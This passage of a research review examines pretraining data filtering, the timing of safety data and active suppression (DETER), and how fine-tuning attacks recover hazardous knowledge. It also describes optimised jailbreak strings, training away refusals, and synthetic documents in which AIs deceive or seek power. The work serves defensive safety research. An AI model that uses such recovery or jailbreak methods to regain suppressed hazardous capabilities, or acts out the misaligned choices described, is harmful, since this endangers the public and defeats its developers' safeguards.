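Learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on facts about one group of people, then fine-tuned them on facts about another. Performance on the original facts collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in text about the original group reduced it and helped restore the lost knowledge.

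However, a collapse in recall may not mean the knowledge is gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) used a similar set-up with invented biographies. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as training continued on the same new facts, and later declined again, more slowly. The models never saw the old facts again, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse. This pattern depended on how the new facts related to the old ones. In one version, the new facts overlapped with both sets of pretraining facts, and recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily instead.

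*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) measured how much of a fact a model retains after it stops giving that fact as an answer. The researchers taught a model facts one after another and tracked the probability it assigned to a standard statement of each. Among facts taught by repeating the same statement, those the model no longer gave as answers kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability. About two-thirds of the wrong answers gave the newest fact. The later facts seem to have displaced the earlier ones as answers without erasing most of what the model had learned.

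These experiments don't show how fast knowledge would fade during annealing. Their models trained intensively on new facts that resembled the old ones, whereas filtered annealing data mixes web pages, science, instructions and encyclopaedia articles, very little of which would compete directly with facts about dangerous viruses. The mix also includes ordinary biology, which may refresh related knowledge, as mixing in old text did for facts about the individuals. But 50 billion tokens is a lot of training, and the raised learning rate could disturb knowledge that survived the low learning rate at the end of pretraining.

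The Deep Ignorance models show that a drop in scores during annealing can be misleading. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model fell from 63% to 47%, and the filtered models fell by 7 to 14 points. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished unfiltered model further on multiple-choice questions, its LAMBADA score rose from 52% to 62% in that comparison. The questions didn't involve predicting last words, so most of the ability had probably survived annealing. Completing a passage is a skill rather than a set of facts, but a fall in WMDP-Bio scores after filtered annealing could be just as easy to reverse.

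### Evidence from partial filtering of medical text

The closest published work on filtering part of a training run uses medical text as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and filtered the medical text. For the largest models, filtering whole documents left the error on medical text as high as in an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Replacing individual medical tokens with a blank marker raised the error to that of an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

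A model trained on unfiltered text for 500 of its 550 billion tokens has used ten-elevenths of its compute on that text. If filtered annealing neither added nor erased knowledge of the subject, late filtering would be equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.1. Medicine makes up much more of ordinary text than dangerous virology does, so the factor of 30 may not carry over to biology. But late filtering would need to cause a great deal of forgetting to get close to a factor of 30.

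For developers who might want to filter only part of the training data, Rathi and Radford report that most of the gains from filtering come early in training, which counts against waiting until the last stage. However, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that medical knowledge was harder to restore when active suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining than when it began at the start. Their method pushes the model away from medical text, while a late filter only removes that text from the remaining training data.

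### An experiment that would decide the matter

The released models already provide half of a clean experiment. It needs four combinations, two of which exist.

| Combination | Pretraining, 500 billion tokens | Annealing, 50 billion tokens | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered throughout | Unfiltered | Unfiltered | Released |
| Late exclusion | Unfiltered | Filtered | Not yet trained |
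| Late exposure | Filtered | Unfiltered | Not yet trained |
| Filtered throughout | Filtered | Filtered | Released |

The researchers should reuse the released models' annealing data. The late-exclusion model would then differ from the unfiltered one only in its annealing text, and from the filtered one only in its pretraining text. The model filtered throughout would serve as the control that was not trained on hazardous text, apart from the small amount its filter missed.

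Annealing takes about an eleventh of a full run, or around 1,420 hours of processor time. Twelve annealing runs, three for each combination, would take only slightly more processor time than one full run. The two existing combinations would be worth repeating because EleutherAI was still uploading the saved states of the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past updates. Without them, a new run starts slightly differently from the original. Repeats would also show how much scores vary between annealing runs, though not between pretraining runs.

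The forecast difference between late exclusion and no exclusion is under 3 points on the multiple-choice questions, so accuracy alone would be a poor measure. The researchers should also record the error on hazardous papers not used in the attack, and the probability each model assigns to the correct answers. Glarou and Jaggi measured this probability because accuracy can stay near chance in small models even as their knowledge changes.

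If the late-exclusion model scores close to the unfiltered one at release, as the forecast suggests, late filtering has failed and there is little point in attacking the model. If it scores close to the filtered model instead, the researchers could fine-tune both models on Wikipedia articles, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the circuit-broken models. If the late-exclusion model then regains its biology knowledge without training on any biology text, annealing only suppressed that knowledge.

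If training on Wikipedia restored nothing, the researchers would next fine-tune both models on the biology papers for 10,000 steps, testing them often in the first few hundred, when any hidden advantage would probably appear. If the late-exclusion model recovered faster, that would suggest that its early exposure to the data still helped it relearn. But the two models come from different pretraining runs, so the researchers would need to test several equivalent forms of each to rule out the rescaling effect that Rosati and colleagues described. If both models still recovered at the same speed, a developer could get the benefits of filtering throughout by filtering only about the last tenth of the training.

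The late-exposure model would show whether hazardous text in annealing alone is enough to teach a model the subject. If it scored close to the unfiltered model, developers would have to filter the annealing data even after filtering all the earlier data. The annealing text would matter less than its quality and timing suggest if the score stayed close to the filtered model's.

If late exclusion failed, researchers would still need to find out how early filtering has to start. EleutherAI released 101 checkpoints from each pretraining run, so researchers could begin filtering at 450, 400 or 250 billion tokens and compare the finished models. Starting earlier takes more compute, and starting at 250 billion tokens would take more than half the compute of a full run.

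## Safety data introduced at different points in pretraining

Nobody appears to have compared such starting points for hazardous biology. Two studies from early 2026 varied when a particular kind of text entered the run, but they measured behaviour rather than knowledge. One counted how often the finished models complied with harmful requests, and the other had models choose between two actions in the role of an AI system. Few other experiments change the timing of data in full pretraining runs, so it's worth working out how much we can infer from these two about missing knowledge.

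### The safety data

The first study used existing data that Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had created for *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness. They left pages scoring 0 unchanged and used a language model to rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context about the harm, for example as a conversation between a parent and a child. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. The team also turned these dialogues into short educational articles on the ethics of the request. They marked harmful text with a warning tag, a special token inserted at 5% of the positions in a passage and never used in safe text.

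The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this data. It then instruction-tuned them all on data that included examples of refusals, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The problems are harmless, but fine-tuning of this kind often weakens a model's refusals. Afterwards, the model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and a model pretrained only on pages scoring 0 complied with 43.8%. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the educational articles lowered it to 20.0%.

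Filtering alone therefore seems to have made the model slightly more compliant. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. But a 5-point difference between two models is weak evidence, and O'Brien and colleagues found the opposite, a slight advantage for filtering, in two of the group's models.

The warning tags allow a different way of generating text, which the team named SafeBeam. Ordinary beam search extends several candidate answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam also calculates how likely each candidate is to be followed by the warning tag. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest. The compliance rate after fine-tuning was about 8% when the pretraining data included tags, and about 30% when tags were used only in instruction tuning, after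 ordinary pretraining.

This comparison may not isolate the effect of tagging early. The model that scored 8% probably also had the rewritten pages, refusals and articles in its pretraining data, because its score matches that of the complete recipe. Those additions may explain part of the gap.

### Four starting points

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety data at the start, after 120 billion tokens of safe text (20% of the run) or after 360 billion (60%). A fourth model trained only on safe text. The researchers tried two versions of the safety data, one with everything and one with only the rewritten pages and refusals.

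The delayed starts resemble a schedule that excludes harmful material early and introduces it late, except that here the material is rewritten or tagged. No model was trained on ordinary web text first and then given the safety data, as would happen if a developer already had an unfiltered base model. Every model that got the safety data kept getting it until the end of pretraining, so the study can't show whether the effects of early safety data would last after the data was removed.

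The researchers measured compliance in the base models, after instruction tuning, and after one pass through GSM8K. They also ran an attack that searches for a string that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure". The table shows which starting points gave the lowest compliance rates.

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
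| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 0% or 20%, with about 20% the best | 0% |
| Optimised string added to the request | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The base models trained only on safe text were the least safe. This agrees with the earlier result from Maini and colleagues but doesn't independently confirm it, because the two studies share data, model size and most of their researchers. The timing of the safety data made the clearest difference after fine-tuning on mathematics.

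Sam and colleagues argue from their findings for introducing safety data early, and most of the SafeBeam results fit that conclusion. Under ordinary decoding, however, the models usually did better when they trained on safe text for a period before safety data was introduced than when they had safety data from the start. The researchers hypothesise that a model needs general knowledge of language and the world before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety, but none of their experiments tests this.

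For SafeBeam, they suggest that training with the tags for longer helps the model recognise harmful text more reliably. The results of the attack with optimised strings are hard to reconcile with this explanation. If longer training with the tags made SafeBeam more reliable in general, the model with tags from the start should have resisted those strings best, but the models with delayed starts did better.

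Adding the safety data barely lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and models that received it earlier scored slightly higher on average. Under ordinary decoding, these models also answered slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused a few more harmless requests, but a larger share of their answers were helpful.

The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate safe from harmful web pages using only the model's final-layer activity at the last token. They fitted it on 500 pages of each kind. The probe separated the pages better in models that started training on safety data earlier. The improvement was slight without tags and much larger with them.

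The result for the tagged models is to be expected, because predicting where a warning tag might appear requires a model to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and the probe tests for that distinction. Good separation did not guarantee safe behaviour. Introducing safety data at 0% of pretraining gave the best separation but did not produce the safest model under ordinary decoding.

### Timing or quantity?

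An earlier start also means more safety data. The model that started at 0% trained for 600 billion tokens with safety data in the mix, compared with 480 billion for the 20% start and 240 billion for the 60% start. If the mix was the same in each case, the 0% model got two and a half times as much safety data as the 60% model. Its results could be due to the amount, the timing or both.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that timing must matter too, because the models did not become steadily safer as the amount of safety data increased. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary decoding, where the model with the most safety data was usually not the safest. It is much weaker for SafeBeam, where introducing safety data at 0% of pretraining was best in three of the four tests, as we would expect if only the amount mattered.

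Even for ordinary decoding, there are other explanations. Safety might improve with more safety data up to some amount and then get worse, for example if too many refusals crowd out other text. The result could also be due to chance. The reported spread in compliance comes from sampling each model's answers five times, which doesn't show how much two pretraining runs with the same data would differ. There seems to have been only one run for each variant, and each run took about a week on 32 high-end chips.

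A cleaner test would give every model the same amount of safety data. A model that starts receiving it 60% of the way through pretraining would then get it at two and a half times the concentration used for a model that receives it from the beginning, so any difference between them could still come from the concentration rather than the timing.

### Text about how AI systems behave

The second study, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), includes one comparison with a fixed amount of data. The researchers asked whether text about AI systems affects how a model acts when told it is an AI. They generated about 11 billion tokens of articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. In about half, the AI acts as its developers would want, which the researchers call aligned. In the rest, it makes the misaligned choice, such as deceiving people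 or seeking power.

Their 6.9-billion-parameter models have the same design as the Deep Ignorance models, and the unfiltered baseline starts from the same saved state, before annealing. The team added the documents at three different times:

- **Throughout:** 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and another 0.5 billion in annealing.
- **Annealing only:** 0.5 billion synthetic tokens, about 1% of the text in that stage.
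- **Continued pretraining only:** 0.5 billion synthetic tokens mixed with 0.5 billion from the annealing data, after the base model was complete.

The last two use the same number of synthetic tokens, and the first uses eleven times as many. For some models, the team also filtered out existing discussion of AI with a blocklist, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the annealing documents.

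The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table covers the 2,671 questions for which the team had generated documents about similar situations. The last column shows results after post-training on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, followed by training on preferences. These figures are averages over four versions of the instructions given to the model.

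| Synthetic documents | When added | Existing text about AI | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Kept | 44.7% | 37.4% |
| None | Never | Filtered | 30.9% | 30.6% |
| Aligned | Throughout | Kept | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| Aligned | Annealing only | Kept | 6.0% | 20.1% |
| Aligned | Continued pretraining only | Kept | 0.9% | 13.3% |
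| Aligned | Throughout | Filtered | 4.2% | 11.1% |
| Aligned | Annealing only | Filtered | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| Aligned | Continued pretraining only | Filtered | 2.8% | 13.5% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | Kept | 50.8% | 24.8% |
| Misaligned | Annealing only | Kept | 67.2% | 45.0% |
| Misaligned | Continued pretraining only | Kept | 73.5% | 45.7% |

When existing text about AI was kept in the training data, the documents changed the base models more the later they appeared in pretraining, even though models that got them late saw far fewer of them. But much of this advantage disappeared in post-training. Among the models trained on aligned documents, the rate of misaligned choices rose by about 12 points in the model that got them last and by only 3 in the model that got them throughout, which left the two almost level. Tests of the base models alone would have made the late documents look much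 more effective.

The results don't show that adding data earlier or later is consistently better. Adding the aligned documents only in annealing gave the worst results after post-training, whether or not the team had filtered the other text about AI. Adding them in continued pretraining, which came later and used the same number of synthetic tokens, worked better. This may be partly because synthetic documents made up half of the text in continued pretraining but only 1% in annealing. Each model was trained only once, so chance could also explain some of the difference. The timings ranked in the same order on the 1,503 questions without matching documents, so the models did not simply repeat what they had read about particular situations.

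After post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on none, while the two models trained on them only late made more. These three models received the same number of misaligned documents near the end of training, so the difference among them must come from the 5 billion earlier tokens, or from chance. Tice and colleagues cite other work suggesting that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to train out later. They have no explanation for why the model trained on misaligned documents throughout showed a sharp fall in its rate of misaligned choices in the first 8.4 billion tokens of annealing, although the share of those documents in its training text had not changed.

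Two of the models allow something close to a comparison between the behaviour of an exposed model and a never-exposed one. Both trained on the aligned documents during continued pretraining, but only one had previously trained on the full range of existing text about AI. After post-training, they made misaligned choices 13.3% and 13.5% of the time. Without the aligned documents, the same difference in earlier text left a gap of almost 7 percentage points. Further training on one billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the original run, seems to have removed any effect of the earlier exposure that was detectable with these questions.

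This is encouraging for developers who want to change how an existing base model behaves. Late documents also reduce general ability less than documents included throughout. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the unfiltered baseline, 47% for both models with late documents and 45% for the model with documents throughout.

It's less clear how long the change lasts. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming examples, and the models generally kept the behaviour they had after post-training. But when the team fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture consistently protected against this. Each of the four models had been given synthetic documents either throughout or not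 at all, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects of documents added late are easier to undo.

Training a model to reason may also weaken the effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up study by OpenAI, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which found that the effects tended to disappear during this kind of post-training.

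### Willingness and knowledge

A model may learn something and not act on it, and an experiment by Baines and colleagues shows how easily this happens. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the price later favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

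The researchers repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, but it could describe the charter's rules as well as before and still claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit.

Those 164 examples came to fewer than 100,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 305 million tokens of biology papers, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is good reason to expect a large gap in how much data is needed. A few examples can teach a model to choose differently between things it already knows how to do, but it has to learn missing facts from text that contains them, and learning one fact about a virus doesn't teach it the next.

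The safe-only models show why timing results for behaviour can't simply be applied to knowledge. Excluding harmful text from the whole run produced the least safe base models in Sam and colleagues' study, but for hazardous biology, exclusion throughout is the most durable method tested so far. These findings are compatible because the study measured how often models complied, not whether their answers were useful. A safe-only model may comply with more requests and still have less of the knowledge needed to carry them out. For an open-weight model, that is arguably better than refusing but retaining the knowledge, since an attacker can easily train away a refusal.

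The safety data also has a different purpose from exclusion. Maini and colleagues deliberately kept the facts when they rewrote harmful pages. Rewriting papers on dangerous viruses in the same way would teach much of the same biology with warnings attached. Sam and colleagues say their methods would probably need more work to address specific capabilities such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

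Sam and colleagues found that safety data often works best when introduced after 20% or 60% of the run, but this doesn't show when to start a filter, because their models saw safe text first and material on harmful subjects later. A developer who followed that order with hazardous biology would eventually teach the model the facts. Their fine-tuning on mathematics tested whether refusals wear off during harmless training, much as fine-tuning on Wikipedia did for circuit breaking. They did not measure how much training on harmful examples each model could withstand, so even for behaviour, their study doesn't show how timing affects the amount of training needed to undo the safeguards.

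The success of the late documents in Tice and colleagues' study is not a reason to expect a late filter to succeed. The documents gave the model a new pattern of behaviour to follow in place of the old one, whereas a late filter adds nothing to replace the hazardous facts the model has already learned.

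## Active suppression begun early or late in pretraining

Besides filtering out hazardous text, a developer can use that text to train the model to predict it badly. Glarou and Jaggi did this at regular intervals during pretraining, with a method they call DETER, and then measured how much fine-tuning it took to undo the effect. They also varied when the suppression began, starting it 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, as Sam and colleagues had done with safety data. Their results are more relevant to exclusion than the studies of behaviour because they measured how much fine-tuning it took to recover knowledge.

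The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. They trained models with 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on about 20.6 billion tokens. A classifier ranked the pages by medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked pages, which made up 20% of the tokens. On labelled test pages, this cutoff caught 99% of the medical pages, but fewer than half of the pages it removed were medical. They took the text for suppression from the top 5%, where 94% of the pages were medical.

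### Gradient ascent between ordinary steps

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error L on each batch of text. Gradient ascent moves them the other way. In simplified form, the two steps are:

- **Ordinary step:** θ ← θ − η∇L(remaining text)
- **Suppression step:** θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the current learning rate, ∇L for the slope of the error, and c for the strength of the suppression. Glarou and Jaggi took one suppression step for every 50 ordinary steps, with c set to 5, or 3 for the largest model. That made about 1,260 suppression steps for the largest model and added about 2% to the computation.

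Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the error it increases can grow without limit. The error on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The slope of this error with respect to the model's score for that token has size 1 − p. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the slope gets steeper as it continues, whereas in ordinary training p rises and the slope flattens. This helps explain why gradient ascent often damages general abilities when developers apply it to a finished model. In DETER, the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps can repair the damage to other subjects.

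The researchers tried six other objectives on the smallest model, including one that stopped lowering p once it fell below the level of random guessing. Plain gradient ascent gave the most resistance for a given loss of general ability.

A test at release can be a misleading guide to how hard suppression is to undo. DETER keeps separate sets of the optimiser's running averages for ordinary and suppression steps. When a 113-million-parameter model was trained with shared averages instead, its error on medical papers at the end of pretraining was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 with separate averages. Yet undoing the suppression took almost the same amount of fine-tuning in both versions. Sharing the averages also badly damaged the model's predictions on biology papers.

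### How much suppression adds to filtering

To attack the models, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned them on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They counted the tokens each model needed to match the error of an unfiltered model of the same size on unseen PubMed papers. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached that error fastest.

The researchers compared DETER with two other methods. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) works much like circuit breaking, except that it pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted text towards a random direction. They applied it to the finished filtered model, using as much medical text as DETER had. The other method was Rathi and Radford's token filtering, without any suppression. The last three columns show the training needed for recovery as a multiple of that needed after document filtering alone.

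| Parameters | Document filtering, tokens to recover | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 1.34× | 1.26× | 3.05× |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 1.43× | 1.51× | 4.07× |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.40× | 1.50× | 13.53× |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 1.47× | 2.16× | 20.36× |

Suppression during pretraining made recovery much slower than RMU did, and the advantage grew with model size. The comparison was fair to RMU, since the researchers searched many settings and chose the most resistant ones that kept general performance broadly comparable. In the largest model, RMU raised the error on medical papers to 4.05 above the unfiltered model's, but fewer than four fine-tuning steps removed the difference.

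Applying gradient ascent after pretraining gives a closer test of timing, because it uses the same objective and medical documents as DETER. At 521 million parameters, this increased the training needed to recover the filtered model's medical performance by only about 5%. But the two treatments also differed in strength. The late version raised the error on medical papers to about 0.5 above the unfiltered model's, while DETER raised it to 11.1 above. The ordinary training steps between DETER's ascent steps may allow a developer to suppress a subject this strongly without ruining the rest of the model.

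The ratios are imprecise. Each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens, and filtering alone lasted only two and a half to three steps at every model size, so one step more or less would change the ratios considerably. The growth with size is probably still real, because the suppressed models went from lasting about 10 steps to about 51 as size increased.

As a share of pretraining tokens, the training needed to recover the excluded subject after DETER was 0.017% for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest. With filtering alone, it fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. Larger models, which had more training, regained the subject more quickly, and suppression offset most of that speed-up.

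It's unclear why the suppressed models are more resistant than the filtered ones. Both trained on the same ordinary text, so the suppressed models can't have learned less medicine from it. The extra resistance must come from the state gradient ascent leaves the weights in, which makes the rescaling effect described by Rosati and colleagues especially relevant. Glarou and Jaggi tuned the learning rate of each attack but did not try rewriting the weights, and doing so might remove some of DETER's advantage.

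### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

In the comparison of starting points, every model trained on filtered text from the beginning, and only the suppression started late. The researchers kept the number of suppression steps the same by spacing them more closely after a later start, with one every 40 ordinary steps for the 20% start and one every 20 for the 60% start. They also adjusted the strength of the suppression so that all models of one size had about the same error on general web text. The biology column shows how much each model's error on the correct answers to biology questions exceeded the unfiltered model's. A lower number means the model kept more of its knowledge of biology, which is close to the suppressed subject.

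| Parameters | Start of suppression | Added error, biology questions | Recovery cost relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% | 1.01 | 3.05× |
| 113 million | 20% | 0.90 | 3.01× |
| 113 million | 60% | 1.18 | 3.67× |
| 224 million | 0% | 0.73 | 4.07× |
| 224 million | 20% | 0.72 | 6.11× |
| 224 million | 60% | 0.96 | 6.78× |
| 521 million | 0% | 0.70 | 13.53× |
| 521 million | 60% | 1.02 | 16.01× |

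Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining gave the most resistance at every model size, but it also did the most damage to biology knowledge. At 521 million parameters, starting at 0% gave about 85% as much resistance as the late start and did less damage to biology and general knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that early suppression becomes more attractive as models grow.

The evidence for that trend is mixed. The early start kept 83% of the late start's resistance in the smallest model, 60% in the next and 85% in the third, so the share did not rise steadily. However, the extra damage that the late start did to biology grew with size, from 0.17 to 0.23 to 0.32. The researchers pretrained each model only once, and their three repeats of each attack differed only in the order of the fine-tuning text. They also didn't vary the starting point for the largest model.

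Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, a model has not yet separated the internal features it uses for medicine from those it uses for other subjects. Gradient ascent on medical text would then damage features that other subjects also depend on. Larger models may separate these features earlier in the run, which would make early suppression more selective. This explanation fits the results for the 224-million-parameter models, where starting suppression at 20% of training instead of 0% gave 50% more resistance with no extra damage to biology. It fits the 60% start less well, because waiting longer should have protected biology but led to more damage. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine the models' internal features, so the explanation remains untested.

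The late start may also have worked better for a simpler reason: it concentrated the suppression near the end of the run. In the last 40% of the run, the 521-million-parameter late-start model took two and a half times as many suppression steps as the early-start one, each about three-fifths as large. It therefore received about 50% more suppression in this period, but only about a quarter as much over the whole run.

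A control experiment on the smallest model partly addresses this. The researchers suppressed medicine every 20 steps from the beginning, and recovery took 2.77 times as much training as it did after filtering alone, compared with 3.67 times for the late start. The shorter interval alone therefore doesn't explain the late start's advantage. But to keep general error equal, they set c to 2.2 in the control and 3.8 in the late start, so the late-start model still got stronger suppression at the end.

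Testing whether the effects of early suppression last would require stopping it partway through and continuing with ordinary training. Glarou and Jaggi were still pushing all their suppressed models away from medicine in the final stretch of training, so their results show when to start suppression but not how long its effects last once it ends.

Rathi and Radford seem to have found that timing has the opposite effect. When they delayed token filtering until 40% of the way through pretraining, it became about ten times less effective, measured by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error on medical text. The two results are compatible because a model with a late filter learns medicine freely until the filter starts, while a model with late suppression has had almost all medical documents filtered out from the start, so waiting does much less harm.

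Developers with a model already trained on unfiltered text therefore can't rely on the start-time results. A smaller experiment by Glarou and Jaggi is closer to their situation. They trained 113-million-parameter models on unfiltered text and began suppression 60% of the way through training, while medical pages stayed in the ordinary training data. This made the medical knowledge harder to recover, but combining suppression with filtering gave much more resistance to recovery for the same loss of general ability. They warn that a larger model might have enough capacity to keep its medical knowledge despite the suppression.

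### How durable is filtering alone?

Plain filtering took surprisingly few tokens to undo: 0.10 million at 1,030 million parameters. The Deep Ignorance models, in contrast, stayed below the unfiltered baseline for 10,000 steps of an attack by O'Brien and colleagues. Even the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo DETER are under 1% of the number used in that attack.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia without the articles labelled as biology. They fine-tuned it on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its error on unseen biology articles matched that of a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 85 million tokens of biology. With a stricter filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, it took 92 million.

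| Study | Parameters | Excluded subject | Test of recovery | Tokens on the subject needed to undo filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1,030 million | Medicine | Error on unseen medical papers | 0.10 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Error on unseen biology articles | 85–92 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6,900 million | Hazardous biology | Accuracy on test questions | Over 305 million |

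Model size can't explain these differences. Glarou and Jaggi's 224-million-parameter model is close in size to the Wikipedia model, yet its filtering lasted for about one seven-hundredth as many tokens. Filtering was most durable in the largest model, although larger models usually learn faster. Whether a study measured error or accuracy can't fully explain the differences either, because the two studies that measured error had widely different results.

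The breadth of a subject could affect how much training it takes to restore. Medical papers share a large vocabulary, so training on a small sample of them can improve a model's predictions on many others. The facts behind WMDP-Bio questions are narrower, and learning each one may require a particular document. But biology on Wikipedia is also broad, and restoring it took tens of millions of tokens.

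Leaks in the filter probably account for some of the difference. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in a similar corpus contained no medical tokens, so a filter that removes whole documents leaves many medical passages behind. In an experiment with bilingual stories, Shilov and colleagues found that a filtered model learned a good deal of Spanish when the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text. Token filtering removes many of the scattered passages, but in Glarou and Jaggi's tests it raised the recovery cost by a factor of 2.16 at most, which is far too little to explain a difference of several hundred times.

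A more likely explanation is that Glarou and Jaggi's attack had very little to recover. Before fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's error on PubMed papers was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, so the unfiltered model typically gave the correct next token a probability about 23% higher. Neither model had trained mainly on research papers, so either would improve quickly by learning how papers are written. The filtered model could close such a small gap this way without learning much medicine.

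The researchers' own tests on medical questions support this. They measured the models' error on the correct answers without showing them any options. The table shows how much higher this error was for each 521-million-parameter model than for the unfiltered model.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | When error on PubMed papers had recovered | Fine-tuning tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 | 0.12 million |
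| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 | 0.16 million |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 | 0.18 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 | 1.58 million |

By the time the filtered model had "recovered" on PubMed papers, it was no better at medical questions than before. The same was true of the two smaller filtered models. The 0.10 million-token figure therefore mostly measures how quickly a model adapts to a kind of text, not how long filtering keeps medical knowledge out.

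In the Wikipedia experiment, this shortcut wasn't available because the filtered model had already learned Wikipedia's style from millions of other articles. It had to close the gap mainly by learning biology. The unfiltered model's training text included about 137 million tokens of biology, and the attacker needed roughly two-thirds as many. That is a plausible amount for learning a broad subject almost from scratch, though mixing in other articles may have slowed the attack.

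The strength of the attacks also differed. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest learning rate for each model and used the same optimiser as in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues used a single, low learning rate of 0.00002. A faster attack might have undone their filtering sooner, but both studies found that a filtered model can train on text about a subject and still do worse on questions about it than an unfiltered model.

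Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models to 8 million and 16 million tokens. The suppressed models still scored lower on medical questions than the models with document filtering alone, as intended. But by the end, the models with token filtering, which uses no gradient ascent, scored about as low as the suppressed ones. DETER greatly slows the first part of an attack, but removing scattered medical passages with token filtering may protect just as well against an attacker who keeps training. Nobody has yet tested the two methods together.

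These results don't show that suppression would work on hazardous biology in a model of useful size. The largest model in the study has about a seventh as many parameters as the Deep Ignorance models, and medicine is a much larger and more varied subject than the one Deep Ignorance filtered. A test on models as large as those in Deep Ignorance should count the tokens needed to recover answers to questions as well as the error on papers. It should also fine-tune the unfiltered model on the same papers, so that an improvement in style doesn't count as recovered knowledge.

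## What remains in a model after early exposure

Even if a filter applied late in training made a model forget hazardous biology, an attacker might still restore the knowledge faster than they could teach it to a model that never had it. Measuring this difference requires a comparison with a model that was never exposed. No one appears to have made that comparison for hazardous knowledge, but researchers have made it, or come close, with news topics, spoken languages, invented facts and planted behaviours.

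### A trace that doesn't help

Rosati and colleagues give an exact formula for the toy model described earlier, in which safe examples pull a single weight back towards zero. They number the training steps from 0 to T − 1 and place one harmful example, whose correct answer Y is either +1 or −1, at step i. With a step size of η, the weight ends at cY, where

c = η(1 − η)^(T − i − 1)

The exponent is the number of safe steps that follow the harmful one. The attacker then fine-tunes on the harmful example with step size γ, and after s steps the error is

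½(1 − c)² × (1 − γ)^(2s)

The attack succeeds once this falls to a threshold ε. The table shows the results for η = γ = 0.1, T = 100 and ε = 0.01.

| Safe steps after the harmful example | Size of the weight at release | Error at release | Relearning steps before rounding up | Whole steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmful example last) | 0.1 | 0.405 | 17.56 | 18 |
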